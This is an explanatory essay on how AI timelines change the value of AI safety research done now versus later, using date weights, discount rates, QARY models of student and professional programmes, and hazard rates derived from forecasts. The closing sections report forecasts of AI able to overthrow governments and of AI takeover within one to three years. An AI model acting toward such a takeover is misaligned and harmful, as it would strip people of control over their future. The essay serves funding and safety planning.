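# How AI Timelines Change the Value of a Research-Year Done Now Versus Later

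## Research-years and why their date matters

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The foundations, AI companies and governments that fund it must decide both what research to fund and when it should happen. The right timing depends heavily on when AI systems will gain dangerous abilities, and forecasters disagree about this by decades.

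At the end of 2026, a funder with one grant to make could pay an experienced researcher to work on safety for a year, starting immediately, or pay for a programme that introduces undergraduates to the field. A student who joins the programme midway through a degree and goes on to a doctorate will start independent research about eight years later, around 2034. The programme may well produce more research in total, because a senior researcher's salary covers teaching for many students, and a few of them will stay in the field for their whole careers. But all of that research comes later, so the better option depends on how much a year of research in 2034 is worth compared with a year of research now.

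Funders face this choice. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, compares a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university student group and a set of research stipends. It measures the benefit of each in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), a unit that adjusts for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic.

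### Why people count research-years

A research-year is one year of full-time work by one researcher. The funder values research-years only as a means of lowering the chance of catastrophe. The early steps toward that goal are fairly easy to study: how many students attend, how many go into research, and how long they stay. The last step, how much that research reduces the risk, is harder to study.

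*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 essay by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, carries the calculation through to a final value. Its calculator uses a figure for how much each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk of catastrophe. The default is 5 per cent, the bottom of a range that a commenter on an online forum suggested. The author says that nobody has measured this quantity.

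Counting research-years avoids that guess. If the true figure is half of what someone assumed, the estimated effect of every programme falls by about half, and the programmes' ranking stays the same. This works only if a research-year from one programme does as much good as one from another. Adjustments for ability and topic help with this, but they don't account for when the work is done. A year of work in 2026 may be worth many times more or less than a year of equally able work in 2034.

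The date weight corrects for this. It is the value of a research-year done in a given year divided by the value of an otherwise similar one done now. Suppose the grant buys either one research-year today or, through the student programme, three in 2034. If 2034 has a date weight of 0.5, the programme is worth 1.5 of today's research-years and is the better choice. If the weight is 0.2, the programme is worth only 0.6, so the research-year today is better. The two options are equal at a weight of one third. A weight can also be greater than one, in which case the funder should prefer the later year even if both options buy the same number of research-years.

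### Timelines, deadlines and payoff lags

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold. Forecasters use different thresholds, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts for two. One is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The other is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think the AI researcher will more likely than not arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. Their estimates of the chance that AI reaches the broader threshold before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. These distributions can change a lot in a few months. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster had put the chance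 of the AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* includes a scenario in which full automation of AI research and development comes much later, by the end of 2045. Students who start work in 2034 would be years too late if the AI researcher arrives in 2027, but in the 2045 scenario they would have about a decade to work before full automation.

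A deadline, which is narrower than a threshold, is the date after which a given piece of safety research can no longer affect its intended outcome. A safer way to train a system has to exist before a company trains it, while a better way to monitor the system can still help when it is running. Two research projects can therefore have different deadlines even if both depend on the same AI system, and a deadline can fall before or after the date when a forecaster's threshold is met.

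Research also takes time to reach anyone who can use it. Other people have to read the paper, believe it, and build the method into a working system. The time between doing research and its results being used is the payoff lag. Work done in year *t* with a lag of *L* years can matter only if

*t* + *L* ≤ *D*,

where *D* is the deadline. With a two-year lag, a research-year in 2034 is of use only if the deadline falls in 2036 or later.

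Leaving out the lag can distort an estimate badly. The calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* treats the arrival of human-level AI as the end of a researcher's career and counts work right up to that date. For a student who graduates in 2029, with AI arriving around 2033, that leaves 3.6 working years. The calculator values the first two at 0.3 of an average researcher's year and the rest at 0.7, to allow for inexperience, which comes to about 1.7 quality-adjusted years. A payoff lag of one year would remove the last and most productive year, and the total would drop to about 1.0. (The author has since admitted that the forecast cited for 2033 does not exist, so the example is good for the method and not for the date.)

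### Input and output

A research-year measures the work that goes into research, not the results. This distinction matters more than it used to, because a researcher with better tools may get far more done in a year.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI itself accounts for around 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

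There are several reasons to be cautious about that number. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The estimate also concerns work on making AI more capable, and AI tools may help safety research either more or less than they help that work. Finally, it describes a whole company's progress rather than one person's output. Lifland and colleagues stress this distinction. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI and regard that as a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which does not grow just because the staff work faster.

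A funder can still count research-years as input. If better tools let a researcher in 2034 get twice as much done in a year, that doubling belongs in the date weight for 2034, along with everything else that makes a later year worth more or less. A funder who also raises the number of research-years to allow for those tools counts the same gain twice.

### Three meanings of discounting

People often call a lower weight on later research "discounting", which is confusing because economists use the word for other things. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the economic and philosophical debate, defines the discount factor for a future date as the amount of consumption worth giving up today for one more unit at that date. The discount rate is the speed at which that factor falls. A date weight does a similar job for research labour, but the reasons for it are different.

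One reason to discount is pure time preference, which means giving less weight to well-being simply because it comes later. The main argument against it is impartiality, since a headache next century is as bad as one today. Defenders of pure time preference reply that strict impartiality would require absurd sacrifices. In one calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Greaves discusses, people today would have to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations. GiveWell, which recommends charities by cost-effectiveness, sets its pure time preference at zero, and Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that outside evaluators agreed with that choice.

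This dispute hardly matters for the funder's choice. Pure time preference concerns when people benefit. A research-year in 2026 and one in 2034 may both be aimed at the same event, such as the arrival of a dangerous system in 2037, and would then protect the same people on the same day. The same discount would apply to both research-years, so it cancels out of the ratio of their values.

Money earns interest, which is a separate reason to prefer a dollar now to a dollar later. Interest changes how many research-years a funder can buy but not the value of each. At a real return of 5 per cent, a grant held back for eight years grows by a factor of 1.05⁸, or about 1.48. If salaries have not risen, the funder can then buy 1.48 research-years instead of one. The funder does better by waiting only if the date weight for 2034 is above 1/1.48, or about 0.68. One answer in *How do AI timelines affect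 the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an online discussion, likewise treats investment growth and the falling value of future work as separate influences on how fast to spend.

A date weight depends only on the expected usefulness of the research itself, so it shouldn't be based on a discount rate borrowed from economics, which is set for other reasons. In Greaves's table of published rates, the climate economist William Nordhaus uses 5 per cent a year. One point is for pure time preference, and the other four are there because he expects people to be richer later, so an extra dollar will do them less good. Applied to research, that rate would give 2034 a reasonable-looking weight of about 0.67, but neither reason for the rate has to do with AI or research.

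### Marginal value and logarithmic returns

The value of one more research-year, which economists call its marginal value, depends on how many there are already. It usually falls as the total rises, since people tend to pick the most promising problems first.

A common way to model the fall is to assume logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose 100 researchers are at work on a problem, and doubling their number would raise the chance of solving it in time by 5 percentage points. Then the gain from any expansion is

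gain = 5 × log₂(new total ÷ old total).

Going from 100 to 200 researchers is one doubling and adds 5 points. The next 100 researchers add only about 2.9 points, and the 100 after that add about 2.1, which completes the second doubling. The value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, so an extra researcher adds half as much in a field of 200 as in a field of 100, and a third as much in a field of 300.

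*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) derives this shape of returns from uncertainty about how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem is about equally likely to need between 100 and 1,000 research-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. Then going from 100 to 1,000 research-years raises the chance of success as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, with a tenth of the work. Cotton-Barratt calls the fit very approximate, and it must eventually break down because the chance of success cannot exceed 100 per cent.

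Evidence from elsewhere supports falling returns better than it supports this particular curve. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) found falling returns among researchers in Québec, but they studied giving more money to the same researcher, which is not quite the same as adding researchers to a field. Grant-makers differ over how steep the fall is. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy said it tends to treat the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a gentler curve for GiveWell's grants. Doubling the total cuts marginal value by about 23 per cent on the gentler curve and by 50 per cent on the logarithmic one.

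The real headcounts in safety research are close to those in the example. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of 300 for 2022. Its author used team pages, LinkedIn and published output to make an intuitive guess for each organisation, and one reader argued that the count might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. If the count is too low by the same factor in both years, the ratio between them stays the same, and under logarithmic returns so does the relative value of one more researcher.

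However, the right total is the one in Cotton-Barratt's model, which counts all the relevant work that anyone will do on the problem before the solution is needed, including work that nobody has started yet, rather than headcount in a single year. If the deadline were certain to be 2040, a research-year in 2027 and an equally productive one in 2034 would add the same amount to this total, so a growing field would not by itself make the earlier one worth more.

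### What moves the date weight

Five forces pull the date weight away from one.

The deadline may arrive before the results do, and since that danger grows with every year of delay, it favours early work.

Loss of relevance, by contrast, makes early research less valuable, because research on today's AI systems may not fit the ones that eventually matter. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word "nearsightedness" for the handicap of working on a problem before its shape is clear.

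AI systems that do research themselves can make a later researcher more productive, and they may one day produce so much work that an early human contribution turns out to be unnecessary. Both effects favour later research-years. But once these systems need no human help, a human research-year adds very little, which favours the years before that point.

Early work can also lead to more work later, by attracting people to the field or opening up a topic that others develop, which favours starting soon.

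Diminishing returns also favour early work, because the deadline is uncertain. If the deadline comes soon, little research will have been done by then, so each research-year will matter more, and only people already doing the research will be able to contribute.

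## Fixed discount rates in existing research-year models

In the models behind that comparison of student programmes, which the Center for AI Safety introduced in July 2023, research a year from now is worth 20 per cent less than research today. The same rate applies to every later year and every research topic. The discount takes seconds to apply, and in some cases the programme a funder should prefer depends on it.

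### Building a QARY

One QARY is a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field who is at the peak of their productivity. The scientist does the work now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling AI systems. A professor's year counts as 10 QARYs, and a PhD student's or an engineer's as 0.1. A year of research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system, counts for ten times as much as a year on adversarial robustness.

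The modellers multiply these weights together and add up the result over the 60 years after a programme starts:

QARYs per participant = researcher type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) d*t*

They do this once assuming the programme runs and once assuming it doesn't. The difference, summed over all participants, is the programme's benefit. Dividing this benefit by the programme's cost in millions of dollars gives its cost-effectiveness.

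*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a simple case in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, and without the programme none would do any safety-relevant work. Before discounting, each student contributes 0.02 × 58 years, or 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars. At the 20 per cent discount rate, the 58 years count as only 2.9, and the programme's total falls to less than 0.6 QARYs.

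Programmes for professionals usually work by slightly changing what many people study. In its evaluation of such programmes, the Center for AI Safety assumes that the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition at a machine learning conference, moves 2 per cent of the later research by scientists, professors and PhD students towards trojans. This raises the average for their research on the relevance scale from 5.05 to 5.15, and nearly all of the contest's benefit comes from that rise continuing over many years. The evaluators got such figures by asking practitioners what they believed and adjusting the answers for consistency, which they admit is not a robust way to estimate something so important.

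### The case for 20 per cent

The modellers base the rate on how research fields grow. New subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so someone who joins when there are three researchers can influence what the next 300 work on. Someone who joins that early is also less likely to do something that others would have done anyway. The modellers suggest that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, might have 20 per cent more researchers today if it had started a year earlier. They think these effects make even a 30 per cent rate plausible. They mention AI timelines only in one bracketed sentence, where they note that shorter timelines would also raise the rate.

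This is a thought experiment, and its 20 per cent figure is a guess. The conversion from field size to discount rate is also slightly off. If a year's head start makes a field 1.2 times as large, losing that year leaves it at 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the size it could have had, which is a loss of 17 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the example is about founding a subfield, while most students in these programmes will join existing topics, where they will usually have much less influence on the field's direction. Crowding by itself also does little to support the argument, because with a known deadline an early research-year and a late one add equally to the total.

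The modellers say there is no consensus on the rate. Some people think the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems and better concepts than anyone has yet. On this view, the research discount rate could be negative, making a later research-year worth more than one now.

### What the rate does over eight years

With a constant rate *r*, the date weight of a research-year that starts *t* years from now is

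date weight = (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the weight for 2034 is 0.8⁸, or 0.168, so one research-year today is worth about six in 2034. At 30 per cent, it is worth about 17. For someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable with each year of waiting, the weight for 2034 is 1.2⁸, or 4.3, and a research-year today is worth only 0.23 of one in 2034. That person and someone who discounts at 20 per cent differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of the same work.

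In the earlier example, a grant could buy one research-year today or three in 2034. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the three later ones are together worth 0.5 of a research-year today, so the funder should pay the experienced researcher. The two options are equally valuable at a rate of about 13 per cent. A funder who accepts the argument about growing fields but thinks it is half as strong as the modellers do would use 10 per cent, and should choose the students.

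A constant discount rate also limits how much any career can be worth. At 20 per cent, successive years count as 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which add up to only 5 even if the career never ends. (The limit is about 4.5 if the value falls continuously through each year, as it does in the models.) For a career that starts in 2034, the limit is 5 × 0.168, or 0.84, so the work of a researcher who started then and never retired would be worth less than one research-year today.

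This ceiling is easy to miss. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) estimated that the camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks, spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. In the discussion that followed, Holton tried to compare this with the Center's figures by assuming that each new researcher would contribute 10 QARYs after discounting. At $30,000 per researcher, that comes to 333 QARYs per million dollars.

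Joel Becker replied that 10 was implausible, since at the Center's rate an infinite career adds up to 5. He also pointed out that the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then counted ten consecutive years of work as about 4.5, assumed that half of the recruits would become scientists, and ignored the rest, which lowered his estimate to about 75 QARYs per million dollars. He added that new researchers take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would halve the value again, to about 38, because 0.8³ is 0.51. That is a little over a ninth of his original estimate. The discount rate accounts for a factor of a little over four in the reduction, and the treatment of engineers for the other factor of two.

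### Student programmes against professional ones

The Center's evaluations give cost-effectiveness at each stage of the calculation, which shows roughly how much the date of the research matters. The "before" column accounts for ability and topic. The "after" column also accounts for the 20 per cent rate, changes in productivity over a career, and the chance that people leave AI. NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

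| Programme | Participants | Cost | QARYs per $1M, before | QARYs per $1M, after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | High school students | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 | 72-fold |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | Undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 53-fold |
| University student group | Undergraduates and PhD students | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 | 20-fold |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 | 53-fold |
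| Trojan Detection Challenge | Professionals | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 | 14-fold |
| NeurIPS workshop | Professionals | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 | 14-fold |
| NeurIPS social | Professionals | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 | 14-fold |

Discounting alone could produce most of these falls. Discounting at 20 per cent cuts the value of a steady stream of research over 60 years by a factor of about 13, close to the fall for the professional programmes. The factor rises to 20 if the research starts in year 2, and to 69 if it starts in year 8, when today's third-year undergraduates would be finishing a doctorate. The student group does better than the other student programmes because some of its members are already doing PhDs, and the Atlas Fellowship does worst because its participants are the youngest.

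The adjustments reverse the order of the two kinds of programme for at least one pair. Before the adjustments, undergraduate stipends are more than three times as cost-effective as the Trojan Detection Challenge. Afterwards they are slightly less cost-effective, at 340 against 390. A slightly lower discount rate would close the gap. If research from the stipends came four years later on average than research from the contest, a rate of about 17 per cent would make the two equal.

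The workshop and the social are much harder for the stipends to overtake, because even before discounting the workshop is 2.6 times as cost-effective as the stipends and the social about 22 times. The Center for AI Safety also plotted every programme's cost-effectiveness against the discount rate, including negative rates, and the stipends rank first when the rate is very low. Given the gap before discounting, that rate is probably well below zero, meaning that research gains value with each year of delay.

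The discount rate usually matters less when comparing programmes of the same kind. The three professional programmes always rank in the same order because all of them affect research straight away. Most of the student programmes also keep their order, but one of them, the student group, moves from first at very high rates to joint last at very low ones.

The Center also estimated the value of paying a talented scientist to spend a year on trojans, which is closer to the funder's choice between a researcher today and students who start later. It assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the standard relevance, at a cost of $500,000. The year is worth 84 QARYs instead of 100, mainly because the discount applies even within the year. That is about 170 QARYs per million dollars, a little more than the student group and half as much as the stipends.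 So even at a 20 per cent discount rate, some programmes that produce research much later can be more cost-effective than research now if they are cheap enough.

None of these rankings deserves much confidence, whatever the discount rate. One reader worked through the code for the social and found that it assigns the event about half a QARY per attendee, which he thought surprisingly high for a social. The topic can matter even more than the date. For a hypothetical prize like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with a smaller award and a topic ten times as relevant, the evaluators estimated 9,900 QARYs per million dollars instead of 390. They say that plausible views about the relevance of different topics could change a professional programme's value by a factor of more than a thousand. At a 20 per cent discount rate, a delay would have to last about 31 years to reduce the value by a factor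 of a thousand.

### Evaluations since 2023

The 2026 career calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* has no discount rate, only a cut-off that ends a researcher's career when human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), arrives. The author reasons that by then AI will either have solved the remaining problems or killed everyone.

If the user replaces the 2033 date with a forecast of about 2040 from people with strong prediction records, the 2029 graduate's working years rise from 3.6 to between 10 and 11. But a constant 20 per cent rate gives a career starting three years from now at most 5 × 0.51, or about 2.6 QARYs, whether AGI comes in 2033, in 2040 or never.

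In May 2026 the calculator's author corrected another error besides the non-existent forecast for 2033. The post had credited the forecasting group Samotsvety with a 0.75 per cent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25 per cent. The author had used an AI model to help find sources, and said that other numbers in the post were probably wrong too. He now endorses it only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

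The method's weakness is that it treats a single cut-off date as certain. It gives full weight to a research-year that ends just before that date and none to one that starts just after it. If the date is uncertain, the weight should fall gradually over the years in which AGI might arrive.

Most evaluations of training programmes don't choose a discount rate. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found only one that publishes its full cost per outcome. None publishes a comparison with similar people who did not take part, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Without such a comparison, it is hard to estimate how many research-years a programme adds, and discounting them by date would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

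People who run programmes still care a great deal about timing, even if they don't quantify it. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, replied to the audit that its main goal is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible. He expects AGI within a few years. He cited a survey in which 10 per cent of MATS alumni said the programme had brought their publications forward by more than six months.

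The value of that head start depends on the research discount rate. At 20 per cent, doing the same research half a year earlier makes it worth 12 per cent more. At 30 per cent, it is worth 20 per cent more, and at zero the head start adds nothing unless the researcher does extra work in the time saved.

### What a single rate hides

A single discount rate combines several largely unrelated factors, so two people can agree on the rate for different reasons. Suppose one funder uses 20 per cent purely because the field is growing. Another thinks there is a 30 per cent chance each year that research will come too late, but that better tools and a clearer view of the problem make the remaining work 14 per cent more valuable each year. The second funder multiplies 0.7 by 1.14, gets about 0.8, and also uses 20 per cent.

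Now suppose that new forecasts halve the yearly chance of being too late, to 15 per cent. The first funder has no reason to change anything, but the second should multiply 0.85 by 1.14, which gives a rate of about 3 per cent and raises the date weight for 2034 from 0.17 to 0.78. This reverses the decision about the grant, because three research-years in 2034 are then worth 2.3 research-years today. Nobody could work this out from the original 20 per cent alone.

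The argument for the Center's discount rate is almost entirely about growing fields, which is a serious weakness. If growth alone justifies a 20 per cent rate, then a 10 per cent yearly chance that research will come too late should raise it to 28 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* rates it more likely than not that AI systems able to replace the best human researchers will arrive during 2027. For research with a deadline near that date, even 30 per cent is probably far too low.

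A constant rate also makes the weight fall by the same percentage every year, so it drops by a fifth from 2026 to 2027 and again from 2044 to 2045. The modellers' argument doesn't support this, because it concerns the early years of a subfield, and the advantage of arriving early should shrink once growth levels off. The danger of missing a deadline is also unlikely to be the same every year. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive between 2030 and 2033 would want a weight that falls slowly at first and then steeply, which no constant rate can produce.

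Finally, the rate is the same for all research. A topic with three researchers may well gain 20 per cent from an extra year's head start, but one with several hundred would probably gain less. Topics also differ in how long their results take to reach users and how well those results will apply to later AI systems. The QARY formula could allow for some of this, because relevance is inside the integral and can vary from year to year. In the Center's evaluations, however, relevance varies because participants move between topics, while each topic keeps a fixed weight. The evaluations therefore discount a study of a flaw in one current AI system at the same 20 per cent a year as a test that researchers could use on many later systems.

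## The chance that research arrives too late

Lateness is the easiest factor to quantify among those hidden in a single discount rate, because forecasters already publish much of what a funder needs. The funder wants the survival probability, S(*t* + *L*), which is the chance that the deadline has not passed when work done *t* years from now comes into use after a payoff lag of *L* years.

Research done today also takes time to reach users, so it can be too late as well. If early and late research differed in no other way, the date weight would be

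date weight = S(*t* + *L*) ÷ S(*L*).

Suppose the lag is two years. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the deadline is more than two years away, and a 40 per cent chance that it is more than ten years away, the weight for a research-year in 2034 is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

### From a median to a yearly rate

The hazard rate is the chance that the deadline arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before. With a hazard rate of 10 per cent every year, the survival probability is 0.9 after one year, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. For any constant hazard rate *h*,

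S(*t*) = (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

The date weight is then (1 − *h*)ᵗ⁺ᴸ ÷ (1 − *h*)ᴸ = (1 − *h*)ᵗ. This is the exponential discounting formula that the Center for AI Safety uses, with the hazard rate in place of the discount rate. The lag cancels out, so a year's delay reduces the value by the same fraction whether results take six months or ten years to reach users.

People often sum up their timelines as a median, the date by which they think AI is 50 per cent likely to have reached the threshold. If the median is *m* years away and the hazard rate is constant, then

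*h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*).

A median 12 years away gives a hazard rate of about 5.6 per cent a year, and a median 4 years away gives about 16 per cent. Lateness alone would justify the Center's 20 per cent discount rate only if the median were about three years away, or early 2030 if counted from the end of 2026. A 30 per cent rate would need a median less than two years away.

### Why the hazard rate changes

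Few serious forecasts have a constant hazard rate. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. Ord loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, 12 years after he wrote. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10 per cent chance on either side. A constant hazard rate with the same median would give an 80 per cent interval of about 2 to 40 years.

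Ord also puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Together, his figures give an average hazard rate for each period:

| Years after March 2026 | Chance that transformative AI is still to come at the end | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 90% | 3.5% |
| 3 to 5 | 80% | 5.7% |
| 5 to 12 | 50% | 6.5% |
| 12 to 100 | 10% | 1.8% |

The essay also presents a probability distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is known for short timelines. The distribution is for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

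Ord splits the same forecast by US presidential term, with 28 per cent in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later still. These shares imply a hazard rate of about 11 per cent a year until January 2029, 15 per cent during the next term and 10 per cent during the one after. A constant rate with the same median would imply little more than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the threshold after 2050, whereas Kokotajlo put that chance at 10 per cent or more.

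The hazard rate starts low if AI still has some way to go before the threshold. It falls later because a long wait is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose a funder thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the hazard rate at 20 per cent a year and another who puts it at 4 per cent. The funder's own rate for the first year is the average, 12 per cent. If ten years then pass without AI reaching the threshold, the first forecaster has only about a 14 per cent chance of being right, and the funder's rate drops to about 6 per cent. Ord argues for broad timelines partly because he thinks it unreasonable to be confident in a narrow range of dates when well-informed people disagree so much.

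The hazard rate can start to fall early. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, published forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, put the chance of one at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. These forecasts imply a hazard rate of about 24 per cent a year until 2030 and 13 per cent a year over the next five years.

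If the hazard rate changes over time, the payoff lag no longer cancels out. Suppose one project's results will be ready for use in January 2029 and another's in January 2033. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, delaying both by four years cuts the first project's chance of being in time from 72 to 37 per cent, a loss of about half. The second project's chance falls from 37 to 24 per cent, a loss of about a third. The slower project is less likely to be in time, but it loses less from the delay because most of the high-risk years come before its original completion date.

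Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book. He used to think that AI was too close for him to write another one. A book takes about five years to have an impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should stick with it about half the time, because it is often several times better than the next best.

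The 80 per cent is a survival probability rather than a date weight, because it compares the book with the same book in a world without a deadline. A writer deciding whether to start now or in seven years needs the ratio of two survival probabilities, which on Ord's figures is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. For a writer with much shorter timelines, the survival probability of a book started now would also be lower than 80 per cent.

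### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several forecasts became much shorter in November 2026, after METR found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that naively extrapolating from that finding implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029 at over 50 per cent. In March he gave 28 per cent for a very similar threshold. In the same debate, Ege Erdil, a long-standing sceptic of short timelines, says about 20 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which would imply only about a 10 per cent chance before 2029 if the hazard rate were constant. The thresholds may differ slightly, but it seems that even a forecaster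 with a late median can see substantial risk in the next two years.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is worried about an even shorter period. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports his estimate for an AI takeover in the next year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his estimate rises to nearly 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. If both takeover estimates assume the same conditions, his hazard rate rises from 10 per cent in the first year to about 25 per cent in each of the next two.

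Lermen's *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) collects forecasts of fully automated AI research from the companies trying to achieve it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. In May, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen warns readers to consider who is making these statements.

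The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects the same milestone somewhat later. The blog Multiplier roughly summarises his views as a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |
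| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | 33% |
| Clark | AI research with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | 29% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 28% |
| Greenblatt | Fully automated AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 | 15% between the two dates |
| Christiano | An actual AI takeover | 10% within a year | 10% |
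| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | 20% before 2029 | 10% |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 | 5.6% |

This table does not rank forecasters by optimism, because their forecasts use different thresholds, cover different periods and were made in different months. Ord's forecast dates from March, but he still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away when he recorded *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) in July.

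The shortest forecasts deserve some caution. Using several methods, Lifland and colleagues forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as it apparently did. That miss is a good reason to shorten timelines, but it also shows that the model can be badly wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

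A funder who follows the latest forecast closely will also change plans often. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Assuming a constant hazard rate, that raises the yearly chance of its arrival from about 16 to 27 per cent, and the weight for research eight years away drops from 0.25 to under 0.09.

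Many of these forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a funder needs a probability that accounts for a possible slowdown. Suppose a forecast gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will cross a threshold by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and the funder puts the chance of a pause that would prevent this at 25 per cent. The chance of crossing the threshold by then falls to 45 per cent, and the survival probability rises from 40 to 55 per cent.

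### Which event is the deadline?

A deadline can differ from a forecaster's threshold, so a funder has to choose which event to use. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including AI taking over AI research, a visible AI takeover and human extinction. The closest to a research deadline is the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. That point could come well before a visible takeover, or years after AI automates research if people keep control of the systems doing it.

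Under Christiano's forecasts, research that comes into use a year from now has about a 67 per cent chance of being in time if the deadline is the existence of AI able to overthrow the government, and about a 90 per cent chance if the deadline is an actual takeover.

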